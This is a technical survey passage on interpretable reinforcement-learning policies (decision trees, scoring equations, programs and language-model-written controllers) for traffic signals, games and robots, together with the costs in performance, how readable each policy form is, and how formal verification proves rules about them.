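A constrained policy can perform badly because its form cannot represent the values of actions, because no setting of its parameters produces good choices, or because good settings exist but the training method does not find them. The Murray experiments contain likely examples of each.

Ordinary Q-learning and DRQ both required Equation 1 to match values, which it could not do. DRQ did so much worse than the other variants that Ault and colleagues left it off their graph. Equation 1 produced good choices with parameters from CMA-ES, so neither failure shows that the formula itself leads to poor choices.

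The polynomial and Fourier functions probably failed under CMA-ES because they could not represent good choices. They had more than 100 rounds of search, while Equation 1 matched the actuated controller in medium traffic after about 25. The polynomial had improved somewhat, though, so it might have succeeded with a longer search.

These failures also do not show that monotone scores reduce performance. Ault and colleagues call both functions regulatable, but a Fourier series is a sum of waves. Its score can rise and fall as a measurement grows, which violates Definition 1, unless the designer keeps only the slowest wave for each measurement.

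PPO failed in heavy traffic because its search missed good parameters. CMA-ES found parameters for the same formula that worked well on the same day. Poorer search also explains at least part of the gap between DRHQ and CMA-ES, though CMA-ES had the better measure of delay too. One remedy that Ault and colleagues mention, from a 2019 paper by Laval and Zhou, keeps the formula but changes the search by training in light traffic before heavy traffic.

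A single good set of parameters proves that a policy form can represent good choices. Proving that it can't requires a method that rules out every alternative, like the solver of Vos and Verwer, because even many failed searches could have missed a good set. Such methods work only on small problems.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, support the distinction between values and choices with a formal result. They constructed a task in which good choices are easy to represent and values are not. The agent sees a diagram of a logic circuit, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and picks one gate to work out at each step. It earns a reward only if the circuit's final output is 1. To act well, it only needs to pick a gate it has not yet worked out and whose inputs it already knows. Checking for such a gate takes very little computation,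 however large the circuit.

To know the value of the starting state, however, the agent would have to evaluate the whole circuit in advance to find its final output. This problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most theorists believe that such problems cannot be efficiently split into many small calculations done at once, which is how a neural network with a fixed number of layers works. If they are right, no such network of moderate width can represent the values, even though a very simple one can represent the policy.

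This supports the reasoning behind DRHQ. But Feng and Zhong built the task to separate values from choices, and the theorem doesn't show that traffic signals have the same property. And "easy to represent" means that a small circuit or network exists, but a person might still be unable to read it.

### The price in other tasks

Kohler and colleagues made the widest comparison, producing about 40,000 substitutes for neural networks on 16 tasks. The substitutes were linear formulas, decision trees of up to 128 nodes, oblique trees (whose tests combine several measurements) and small networks with at most two layers of 16 units. They used decision time and program size as proxies for simulatability.

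On simple control tasks, the substitutes almost always matched their teachers. On simulated robots and Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best of the imitation methods. Among the substitutes, small networks tended to earn the most reward on simple control tasks and trees on Atari games. When Kohler and colleagues weighed reward against either measure of readability, the best compromise was a small network for the moon lander and a tree for Pong.

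On the moon lander, simplifying the policy did not reduce reward until the policy became very simple. On Seaquest, a submarine game, every substitute failed. Its state has 180 numbers describing the objects on the screen, and the player has 18 possible actions. Some substitutes did solve Pong, which has only 20 numbers in its state and six actions.

Kohler and colleagues also tested which features of a task best predict how readable its good substitutes are, using decision time and program size as proxies for readability. The number of measurements in the state was the strongest predictor of both, with about 81 per cent of the total importance for decision time and 36 per cent for program size. This suggests that good substitutes may be hard to read for an intersection with dozens of measurements. Part of the effect, however, arises because a linear formula needs one multiplication per measurement,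 so it takes longer to compute as measurements are added, even if the task is easy.

The failure on Seaquest is ambiguous in the same way as the failures in Murray. Perhaps no small policy plays the game well, or perhaps imitation from a limited number of examples did not find one. The study included only about 400 substitutes for all four Atari games, and none learned directly from reward. The successes also call for caution, because "solved" means that a policy passed a threshold, and some thresholds were lenient. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, Kohler and colleagues lowered the threshold from the usual 3,800 to 2,000 because the teacher itself scored only about 2,200.

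A substitute can also perform almost as well as the network but be too large to understand. Bastani and colleagues distilled a neural network controller for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, into a decision tree that earned a reward of 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4 per cent. The tree had 9,757 nodes. A person could still trace one decision through it, perhaps in a dozen or so questions, but nobody could read the whole tree to learn how the robot runs.

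So many nodes may not have been necessary. Some of Kohler and colleagues' much smaller substitutes passed that study's threshold of 3,000 on the same task, although the two studies used different teachers and their scores are not strictly comparable. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues' tree needed just one question to earn the maximum reward.

Their results on Pong show that the performance given up on a single task can depend on the size of the tree. A tree with 31 nodes was enough to tie with the opponent, and a tree that scored 20 was one-sixth the size of one that scored the perfect 21. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* describes how to plot reward against size for any distilled tree by recording the reward after each pruning step.

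Even a tiny policy can give up little performance. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a decision tree to choose when to maintain or repair part of a bridge. The final tree has a single test, based on how much of the part is in each of two condition grades. Its average lifetime cost was 1,594, about 3.5 per cent more than the 1,541 for a neural network. Its outcomes also varied more, with a standard deviation of 730 against 640. Pushing harder for simplicity during training made the policy far worse.

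Wabartha and Pineau (2024) write in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* that linear policies are easy to read but often too limited for hard tasks. They built a network that switches between linear formulas, and the designer limits how many it can use. When there are only a few, a person can study each one. They still found a trade-off between readability and performance in control and navigation tasks.

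All these studies measure reward, for which agreement with the teacher is a poor substitute. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports both measures for trees, linear regression and logistic regression. Trees generally did best and linear regression worst. On the moon lander, one tree chose the same action as its teacher in 78 per cent of states and earned 45.6 per cent of the teacher's reward, but another agreed in only 73 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent. A few disagreements near the ground can crash the craft, while many others may be harmless or even correct the teacher's mistakes.

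High agreement can also mean only that the network was easy to copy. In the same study, one network trained to play Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout the recorded games, so a substitute could match it perfectly by always taking that action. The trees for this game are also hard to interpret, even when they are short, because their inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and a question about the ninth number means little to a reader.

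### Whether a trade-off has to exist

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate models generally have to be complex. He also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, responds that if there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

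She traces the effect to noise. When outcomes are partly random, a complex model fits some of the randomness and does worse on new cases. The modeller therefore has to simplify, and a larger share of the simpler models perform about equally well. Her own example is a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City from very messy records. No complex method did better than logistic regression, and the simpler model let power engineers point out errors in the data behind it.

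*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates the argument with a hypothetical set of 100,000 models, of which the simple ones are a random sample. If 1 per cent of all the models are nearly as good as the best, 526 simple ones are enough to make it at least 99 per cent likely that the best simple model comes close to the best overall. If only 0.1 per cent are that good, 5,156 simple ones are needed. The paper names monotonicity as one of the properties a modeller might look for among the good models.

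In practice, however, simple models are not a random sample, and nobody can check in advance how many models are good, because that depends on cases not yet seen. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign that a simple model is worth searching for, which is that several quite different learning methods perform about equally well on the problem.

The argument only partly applies to control. Rudin notes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Traffic is noisy, but a simulator can generate as many days as computing time allows, and with enough of them, small differences between policies become detectable despite the noise. A policy's choices also determine which states it meets next, so two policies that agree almost everywhere can end up with very different rewards, as the two moon-lander trees did.

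Many equivalent policies exist for some control tasks. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several neural networks on the same set of optimal decisions, starting from different random weights. They used a model checker, a program that works through the reachable states, to confirm that some of the networks behaved identically. By a gradient-based measure, these networks still relied on different inputs. But every policy was a neural network, so the experiment leaves open whether any equivalent policy is simple.

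For one family of tasks, a simple optimal policy provably exists, if simplicity is measured by the depth of a decision tree. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) studied mazes with *k* rectangular obstacles in *d* dimensions. They proved that some decision tree with a depth of order log *k* + 2ᵈ always takes a shortest route. Each question in the tree may combine several coordinates.

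In two dimensions, the construction forms a grid by extending every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze and drawing two more lines through the goal. At least one shortest route to the goal travels from corner to corner of this grid. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the possibilities, then compares the distances to the goal through each of the rectangle's corners and directs the agent to the corner that gives the shortest route.

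With 100 obstacles, there can be 201 lines in each direction. A person could follow one decision, because finding the rectangle takes about 16 questions and choosing a corner takes up to three more. But the lines can create about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree needs a separate branch for each one outside the obstacles. It therefore meets the part of Lipton's test about following a decision but is too large to meet the part about model size. Kohler and colleagues raise a related objection, asking how anyone can be sure that such a tree is interpretable.

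The guarantee also weakens quickly with more dimensions. With 50 measurements, 2ᵈ is about 10¹⁵, so the theorem is useless for a busy intersection. Mansour and colleagues allow for only one kind of randomness, in which a move sometimes fails and the agent stays where it was. They list other kinds of noise and tasks other than mazes as open problems.

Constraints can improve performance by acting as regularisers, which stop a policy from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Kohler and colleagues found that only policies with at least a certain level of readability solved Pong, and they suggest regularisation as a possible reason. Maggiar and colleagues' results with ordering policies are consistent with this, since the rules about stock levels made little difference in a stable market but prevented disasters after the earthquake. Some programs have even outperformed the networks they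 were trained to imitate. However, a constraint helps only when it suits the task. Monotonicity in queue length, for example, does not suit a street whose exit is blocked.

Theory also provides tasks with no simple optimal policy. In another construction by Feng and Zhong, the agent sees a logical formula and can either give up at once for a reward of 0.5 or try to set the variables so that the formula is true, which earns 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The right first move depends on whether the formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete question. Unless P equals NP, no fast procedure answers it correctly for every formula.

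This theorem limits neural networks as much as trees or formulas, so it doesn't show that a network would do better than a readable policy. Mikulincer and Reichman do prove a gap of that kind for monotone networks, but no one has shown that useful control policies resemble the function they use.

Much of the dispute is about whether failing to find a good decision tree shows that none exists. Rudin criticises Breiman for judging decision trees by the results of CART, which does not optimise the tree as a whole. She argues that a tree can be both accurate and readable even if CART does not find it, and modern methods find accurate small trees for many prediction problems within minutes. The search is harder for control. *SPOT* (2025) calls the optimisation of tree policies "notoriously difficult", since the number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth and greedy methods can perform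 arbitrarily badly. An engineer with a deadline may have to accept a loss of performance that a better search would have avoided.

Having many good policies to choose from also has a drawback, because they may differ in ways the reward does not measure. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies an auditor who can only query a policy's action in one state at a time. In the paper's example, a task has many equally likely branches, with one candidate policy for each. Every candidate earns the same reward, but each behaves unusually only on its own branch.

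With 1,000 branches, an auditor who has asked 99 questions has at most a 10 per cent chance of identifying the policy in use. Reaching a 90 per cent chance takes at least 899 questions, and can take many more if the auditor sees only single actions from a policy that acts partly at random. Auditing is this hard because the unusual behaviour is so well hidden. Shihab and colleagues show that it can be easy, even with an enormous number of candidates, when each answer reveals a lot about the policy. Their bounds also apply only to an auditor who cannot look inside the policy. If the policy were a short list of rules, the auditor could read the rule for the unusual branch.

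## Trees, equations and programs as substitutes

An auditor who can read a policy does not have to discover its behavior one query at a time. The policy's form determines what she can learn by reading it. The table compares five forms that researchers use in place of neural networks.

| Form | To explain one decision, the auditor | If she edits the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | follows the answers down one path | a new threshold affects every state that reaches that question |
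| Piecewise-linear policy | finds the piece that applies and reads its weights | a new weight affects every state in that piece |
| Logical rules | finds the rule whose conditions are all true | an extra condition narrows one rule |
| Scoring equation | compares the terms of the competing scores | a new coefficient affects every decision in which its term counts |
| Program | steps through the lines that run | the effect depends on every later line that uses the result |

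### Trees, linear tests and logical rules

For some tasks, a tree can be tiny. The single-test tree for bridge maintenance did almost as well as a neural network. On harder tasks, the trees that VIPER extracts from networks can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. An auditor can still follow one path through such a tree, but to find all the conditions under which the policy takes a certain action, she has to trace back from every leaf with that action.

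Piecewise-linear policies use a few weighted sums instead of many yes-or-no questions. Wabartha and Pineau's network switches between linear formulas for the action itself. A close relative, from Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, uses weighted sums to choose between ready-made rules. It decides which job each machine in a factory should work on next. The policy takes in five measures, including the share of machines that are free (AM) and the balance of load between machines (LD), and first computes

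1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST.

If the sum is positive, the policy favours the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise, it uses a second sum of the same kind to choose between the job with the fewest operations left and the one with the shortest operation.

If all five measures are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the job with the most work goes first. If the share of free machines alone rises to 0.8, the first sum falls to −0.017, and the second sum selects the job with the fewest operations left. The auditor can read from the weight how strongly the share of free machines affects the decision, but not why it should have that effect. She also has to know how the designers defined measures such as the "balance" of remaining job times. The whole policy contains twelve numbers. On eight public sets of scheduling problems, Hu and colleagues found that their method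 outperformed both traditional rules and neural networks, even when trained on only 100 simulated runs.

Logical rules suit tasks whose inputs are true or false. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, train a neural network that they can convert into such rules. Each input *x*ᵢ is 1 for true or −1 for false, and each unit first computes

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + β, with β = δ(max |*w*ᵢ| − Σ |*w*ᵢ|).

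It then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. For example, if two inputs each have a weight of 6 and δ is 1, then β is 6 − 12 = −6. The sum is 6 when both inputs are true and −6 or lower otherwise, so the unit computes "and". If δ is −1, β is 6 and the unit computes "or". A layer of "and" units feeds a layer with one "or" unit for each action. The size of δ starts at 0.1 and grows to 1 during training, because a network that starts with strict logic may learn nothing.

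After training, the software removes every connection that doesn't affect what the policy does, rounds the remaining weights to 6, 0 or −6, and writes out the rules. An engineer can edit a rule and convert it back into a network. Baugh and colleagues report that their networks performed as well as ordinary ones. But if the policy acts partly at random, it needs a separate rule for every combination of "and" units that can occur, which could mean 1,024 rules for ten units. If the input is an image, another network first has to produce the true-or-false facts, and someone has to work out what those facts mean.

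### Searching for the formula as well as its numbers

In traffic control, the main alternatives to neural networks have been equations and programs. Ault and colleagues chose the form of their equation in advance and tuned only its parameters. Later researchers used a computer to search for the form as well.

*π-Light* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses short programs to control traffic signals. For each pair of an incoming and an outgoing lane, the program computes a priority by adding and subtracting vehicle counts, sometimes under an "if" condition. The controller adds up the priorities of the lane pairs that each phase serves and gives green to the phase with the highest total. A phase here is a set of compatible movements, as in the other traffic papers below. A sequence can have at most six steps, with two levels of nesting, and the program cannot multiply two measurements together.

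The program found for one intersection in Hangzhou gives a lane pair one point for each waiting car on the incoming lane and one for each car within 150 metres of the junction. If the outgoing lane holds more than 12 cars, the program subtracts the number of cars on that lane from the score. Ault and colleagues' formula has no such rule for a blocked exit.

A program can be easy to read without being regulatable. The program found for Manhattan has a rule that counts the waiting cars in an incoming lane if the lane holds more than ten cars, and otherwise counts the cars within 200 metres. If the lane holds ten moving cars, all within 200 metres, and the outgoing lane is empty, the score is 10. When an eleventh moving car joins them, the score drops to 0 because none of the cars is waiting. An auditor can find this reversal by reading the program, but nothing in the search prevented it.

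*SymLight* searches for equations instead. It writes each equation as a list of symbols in which operators take their inputs from later in the list. For example, the list +, −, ×, WO, WI, WI means −WO + WI × WI, where WI and WO are the numbers of cars waiting on the incoming and outgoing lanes. A list is complete when its length is one more than the total number of inputs its operators take. Here the plus and times signs take two inputs each and the minus sign takes one, so the complete list has 5 + 1 = 6 symbols.

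The search can use eight measurements and six kinds of operator, with at most six operators in an equation. That still leaves about 4.3 trillion ways to write an equation with exactly six two-input operators. *SymLight* explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. It builds an equation one symbol at a time, favouring beginnings that have led to good equations or that it has rarely tried. It then completes the equation partly at random and runs it in a traffic simulator. Shorter average travel times earn higher scores, and the search keeps the best score each beginning has led to. To avoid senseless completions, it also records which symbols appear together in the ten best equations so far and favours those combinations.

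One equation it found for a Hangzhou intersection gives each traffic movement the priority

LI × DI².

LI measures how full the incoming lane is. DI is the share of all cars at the intersection that are on that lane and close enough to get through in one green light. Another equation from the same intersection was LI × min(DI, DI²), which is the same as LI × DI² because DI lies between 0 and 1.

The equation is regulatable because neither measurement can lower the priority. If DI doubles, the priority quadruples. An auditor can also see that waiting time is not among the eight available measurements, so a car on a side street counts for no more after ten minutes than after ten seconds. While the main road stays busy, the side street may never get a green light unless an outside rule forces the change.

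Both kinds of policy outperformed neural controllers in most tests. The table gives average travel times in seconds from the experiments in *SymLight*.

| Road network | Max-pressure | Best neural controller | Programs of Gu and colleagues | Equations of *SymLight* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, first intersection | 121.2 | 102.9 | 92.3 | 90.1 |
| Hangzhou, second intersection | 138.7 | 121.0 | 119.2 | 118.8 |
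| Los Angeles | 588.2 | 489.9 | 446.1 | 410.3 |

At the second Hangzhou intersection, the difference between programs and equations could be due to chance. Their advantage over neural networks may come from the training objective rather than the form of the policy, because both searches minimised average travel time directly, while neural controllers usually train on local rewards such as queue length.

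None of these papers tests the formula of Ault and colleagues, but three criticize it. Gu and colleagues write that its fixed structure made it perform worse than a neural network, *SymLight* calls it inflexible, and Xie and colleagues are similarly critical. The criticism is plausible given the limits of Equation 1, but the fixed structure cannot fully explain the performance gap, since the same formula performed about as well as a neural network once it was tuned with CMA-ES.

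### A language model that proposes formulas

The method of Xie and colleagues, called PPL-TSC, combines a search for formulas with imitation of a neural teacher. A language model, the kind of AI that writes text and code, proposes the formulas. The search keeps five of them and improves them over up to five rounds, each with four steps:

1. The language model writes a scoring formula as a short Python function. After the first round, it starts from an earlier formula and its results.
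2. Software checks that the formula runs, always gives a finite number and follows some basic principles of traffic control. If it fails, the language model gets an error report and tries again.
3. CMA-ES adjusts a bias for each phase at each intersection so that the policy agrees with its teacher as often as possible.
4. A simulator measures travel times, and the new formula replaces the old one only if its overall score is higher.

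The overall score is the sum of fidelity and performance. Performance is 1 if the student's average travel time is no longer than the teacher's, so being faster than the teacher does not raise the score further. If the student's time is 10 per cent longer, performance is *e*⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.90. Matching the teacher in ten more decisions out of every hundred can offset that loss.

One search costs about 3.5 US cents in language model fees. The finished policy runs without the language model.

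Three of the checks in the second step concern traffic control:

- Demand monotonicity: more demand at a phase must not lower its score.
- Zero-demand minimum: removing the demand must not raise the score.
- Active-phase protection: with equal demand, a phase must not score lower because it is already green. Otherwise the lights might change needlessly.

These checks cover only sampled inputs. To test monotonicity, the software takes recorded traffic states, multiplies one measurement at a time by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, and checks that the score never falls as the measurement rises. If the longest recorded queue is ten cars, the longest tested queue is 15, so a formula whose score starts to fall at 20 cars would pass. The test would also miss a dip between two tested values. Because multiplying zero gives zero, it can't check how the score changes when cars enter an empty lane. Xie and colleagues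 acknowledge that a formula can pass and still behave badly in states outside the samples.

The published formulas are short enough for a reader to check by hand whether they are monotone. At one Hangzhou intersection, the score of a phase is its total pressure, plus the highest pressure in any one direction, plus 0.15 if the phase is already green. More pressure in one direction cannot lower the total or the maximum, so this formula is monotone for every input.

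But the review does not cover the biases that CMA-ES adds afterwards. At this intersection, the biases differ so much that the least favoured phase gets the green light over the most favoured one only if its formula score is at least 0.76 higher. More demand still raises a phase's own score, but the green light can go to a phase with less demand.

The policy as a whole had an average travel time of 84.0 seconds there, compared with 86.0 for its teacher. Max-pressure control made the same choice as the teacher in 81 per cent of states, but its average travel time was 104.0 seconds.

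### How the students compare with their teachers

Xie and colleagues learned formulas from five neural controllers on seven road networks with five traffic patterns each, which makes 35 tests per teacher. One teacher, EcoLight, only decides whether to keep the current phase or switch to the next. They tested its student both with the same two options and with a free choice of phase.

| Teacher | Student's average travel time | Tests in which student was no slower | Fidelity |
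|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight, which shares data between neighbouring intersections | 11.5% shorter | 17 of 35 | 0.71 |
| FRAP, which models competition between phases | 11.8% shorter | 24 of 35 | 0.63 |
| MPLight, a version of FRAP that uses pressure | 0.5% shorter | 21 of 35 | 0.73 |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | 18.1% longer | 15 of 35 | 0.84 |
| EcoLight, any phase | 22.7% shorter | 30 of 35 | 0.48 |
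| TinyLight, a small network for cheap hardware | 8.4% longer | 21 of 35 | 0.64 |

Some of the gains come from comparison with weak teachers. In Manhattan, the average trip took 1,669 seconds under CoLight and 608 under its student, but only 195 under MPLight, so the student was still a poor controller despite far outperforming its teacher. Average gains also obscure cases where the student did worse than its teacher. On the Atlanta network, the average trip took 333 seconds under FRAP's student and 259 under FRAP.

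EcoLight's keep-or-switch student had the highest fidelity to its teacher but the worst travel times. In Jinan, it agreed with the teacher in 84 per cent of decisions, but trips took about twice as long. Errors can build up because one wrong switch changes the phase from which the next decision starts.

The students failed to match two teachers on average, TinyLight and the keep-or-switch EcoLight. Follow-up experiments suggest that missing inputs and too little searching caused this, not the short formulas. EcoLight considers the traffic at both green and red lights, but its student scored each phase using only the traffic that the phase would serve. Giving the student both inputs raised fidelity to 0.94 and made travel times 2.7 per cent shorter than EcoLight's. TinyLight uses more measurements than the others, so there are more possible formulas to search. Using ten formulas over ten rounds,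 instead of five over five, raised fidelity from 0.64 to 0.71 and made travel times 1.5 per cent shorter than TinyLight's.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues changed what the search was trying to achieve and compared the results over 175 tests.

| Goal of the search | Travel time compared with the teacher | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity only | 14.1% longer | 0.68 |
| Fidelity and performance | 7.6% shorter | 0.64 |
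| Performance only | 12.8% shorter | 0.55 |

Optimizing the student only for fidelity raised its agreement with the teacher by four percentage points but greatly increased travel time, which raises the question of why a student should imitate its teacher at all. An agency that had already approved the teacher might want the same behavior in readable form. However, a student that disagrees with the teacher in about a third of decisions does not reproduce that behavior, and its formula cannot explain the teacher's choices.

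Engineers can reuse the formula in another city by setting the biases to zero. Xie and colleagues tested this in 1,050 cases per teacher for FRAP, MPLight and both versions of EcoLight. The students' travel times were on average 33 to 54 per cent shorter than those of the transferred teachers. However, the transferred teachers were weak baselines. When FRAP had trained in Atlanta, trips on the other networks averaged 1,343 seconds under its control, compared with 222 under its students.

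A harder test compared PPL-TSC with three other readable policies, including versions of *SymLight* and of the programs of Gu and colleagues, all adapted to learn from the same MPLight teacher. The average trip in a new setting took 233 seconds with PPL-TSC and between 275 and 306 with the others. The medians were much closer, at 217 seconds for PPL-TSC and between 221 and 235 for the others, so PPL-TSC gained mainly by avoiding severe failures. Under sudden congestion or lane closures, its students performed about as well as their teachers, with travel times only 1.1 per cent shorter on average.

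The formulas are also very small. For a four-phase intersection in Hangzhou, FRAP's students store 47.2 bytes of parameters on average, compared with 5,476 for FRAP. At four bytes per number, that is about 12 numbers instead of 1,369. Equation 1 would need 128 parameters for four options. These figures exclude the memory needed for the formula's code.

### Controllers written as code

In PPL-TSC, the language model writes one formula inside a fixed policy, whereas in *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) it writes the whole controller. For Atari games, the model receives the positions and speeds of the objects on the screen and a list of possible actions, but not the rules of the game. It writes a Python function that chooses an action, receives a record of the resulting game, and revises the function. This cycle continues for 20 games in all, and the software keeps the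 best version.

On Pong, one version scored −8 because it moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and arrived late. The next version moved the paddle towards where the ball would be five time steps later and scored 18 out of a possible 21. But revisions did not reliably raise the score. In 28 per cent of games across all the Atari runs, the score was more than a quarter lower than in the previous game, so every revision needs a new test.

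The programs outscored PPO on all six games when PPO had 100,000 training steps. With 20 million steps, PPO did better than the programs at Pong, Breakout and Freeway but worse at Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. On most games the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps. The programs' scores come from the best single game in each run, so they may overstate how well the programs usually play.

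For simulated robots, the language model writes only a list of 14 quantities, such as the body's tilt, its forward speed and a clock signal. A random search then fits a weight for each pair of quantity and motor. The half-cheetah has six motors, so its controller has 84 weights. It scored 3,959, close to the score of Bastani and colleagues' tree, which has thousands of nodes, although the two studies may not be directly comparable.

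The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker for robots. Ahmed and colleagues used published scores for a single method, CQL. It did worse on all ten tasks and scored about −1 on the half-cheetah. A good score does not always mean a robot moves forward. The simulated humanoid ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point but still earned 473, because it received a reward for every step it stayed up.

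Language models are often better at choosing the structure of a program than its numbers. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues therefore replace every number in a generated program with a placeholder and let an optimiser choose the values (*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, 2025). This raised the reward on all five of their tasks, for example from 62 to 181 for a four-legged robot. Most programs had fewer than 20 numbers to tune.

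The separation could also help an auditor, who could review the structure once and later check only the constants. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether refitting the constants is enough when the physics changes in Flappy Bird, a game in which the player flaps to steer a bird through gaps between pipes. When programs failed under the new physics, they refitted only the constants, which fully restored play in three of five failures. When they reversed gravity, the program needed a different structure.

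*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to the moon lander. The best program landed successfully in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 60 per cent for PPO after about the same amount of practice. The program's average reward was lower, at 144 against 214, because its failures were worse. The paper reports no measure of spread for the 70 per cent. If each rate is based on ten attempts, the number used to score programs during the search, the difference is one landing. The experiment used GPT-4o, an older language model, so newer ones might do better.

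### Whether the code stays short enough to audit

The Pong program has about 20 lines without comments, and an auditor can understand it at a glance. The Flappy Bird program has about 60 lines and more than a dozen numerical thresholds. In three places it checks how fast the bird is falling, then does nothing in either case. A reader would likely assume that falling speed matters there, and would have to follow the code closely to see that it does not.

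Ahmed and colleagues ask the language model for a small number of clear cases, but they do not score shorter programs higher, and they observe that revisions usually add to the existing controller. For robots, they tell the model that including a useless quantity does no harm. It does not harm the search, which can give the quantity a weight near zero, but an auditor still has to read it.

Longer searches might shorten the code. Guo and colleagues report that extending the search cut their program from 80 lines to 59, but their results table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter searches, so it is unclear whether the code shrank or grew. A firm size limit, like the six operators in *SymLight*, guarantees a short policy but may exclude a better one.

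Auditors need to pay attention to the order of lines even in short programs. In a published excerpt from the moon lander program, the code for high altitude first checks whether the craft is falling too fast and, if so, fires the main engine. It checks for tilt only after that. A badly tilted craft in a fast fall would therefore fire its main engine and accelerate sideways. Each line looks sensible on its own, so an auditor has to consider both conditions together to see the risk.

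The instructions for robots also allow a program to store information between decisions. Such a program could act differently in two identical states, so an auditor would need to know its history as well as its code.

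## Proving that a policy obeys a rule

An auditor who reads a short program can still miss a state in which two sensible lines together produce a bad action. Formal verification uses software, called a verifier, that searches for such states and can prove that none exists. The verifier takes the policy, a requirement and, where needed, a model of how the system responds to actions (its dynamics). It writes them as constraints on unknown numbers, with the requirement negated, and looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, a situation in which the policy breaks the requirement. If no solution exists, the requirement holds in every state the constraints allow.

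Suppose a main street scores one point for each standing car, plus half a point for each mile per hour of its approaching traffic. A side street scores one point for each standing car. The main street must never get the green when nobody is standing there and at least 20 cars are standing on the side street. The verifier looks for a side-street queue *q* and a main-street speed *v* such that

*q* ≥ 20, 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 60 and *v*/2 ≥ *q*.

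One solution is *q* = 20 and *v* = 50, so a single fast car could keep 20 drivers waiting. If the engineer doubles the weight on the side street's queue, the last constraint becomes *v*/2 ≥ 2*q*. The left side is now at most 30 and the right side at least 40, so no solution exists, which proves that the revised policy meets the requirement.

This check needs only the policy, because it concerns a single decision. The engineer may also want to prove that no driver on the side street waits more than three minutes. Waiting time depends on how many cars arrive and how fast queues clear, so the verifier also needs the dynamics and has to follow the system through many decisions. A policy that obeys the 20-car rule can still break the three-minute limit, for example by leaving 19 cars on the side street at red for an hour.

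### Counting the cases

Solvers handle linear constraints well, so the difficulty of a proof depends largely on how many linear cases the policy breaks into. A decision tree has one case for each leaf, because the path to a leaf is a set of linear inequalities. The 769-node tree that VIPER extracted for Pong has 385 leaves.

A ReLU unit follows one linear formula when it is on and another when it is off, so each unit can double the number of cases. A neural network that controls traffic with two layers of 100 units could have up to 2²⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁶⁰.

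Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases by computing bounds. Take the two-unit score relu(*x*) − 2 relu(*x* − 1), where *x* is the queue in tens of cars, and suppose the score must be at least 0.5 for every queue from 5 to 15 cars. The first unit's output lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. These bounds put the score between −0.5 and 1.5, which is too wide a range to prove the requirement. The first unit is on for all these queues, so the verifier only has to split the second, which gives two cases. When that unit is off, the score is *x*, which lies between 0.5 and 1. When it is on, the score is 2 − *x*, which also lies between 0.5 and 1, so the requirement holds in both cases.

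Bounds do not always help. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encodes logic puzzles as relu networks with one hidden layer. A puzzle is solvable if some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies a list of conditions, and the verifier can find a counterexample exactly when the puzzle is solvable. A verifier that was fast on every relu network could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle is solvable, which most theorists believe is impossible.

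A tree has few cases to check for a single decision, but the number multiplies with each further decision. If 16 leaves are possible at each step, 40 steps allow up to 16⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10⁴⁸. The solver has to rule out most of them in large groups.

### The proofs of 2018

Bastani and colleagues first used their trees to measure robustness, which is how far the measurements can change before the policy chooses a different action. For each leaf with a different action, a small linear program finds the nearest state that reaches it. If reaching the nearest such leaf requires the ball to be 3 units higher and the paddle 2 units lower, the distance is 3, because distance is defined as the largest change in any one measurement.

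For the 769-node Pong tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. On a neural network trained separately for the same game, Reluplex, then a leading verifier for such networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Its answers were accurate only to 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The tree's small size also helped, since the 7,967-node tree from DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

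Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree wins at Atari Pong, because they had no model of the game's dynamics. Instead, they wrote a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. A 31-node tree played it perfectly in tests of 250 steps.

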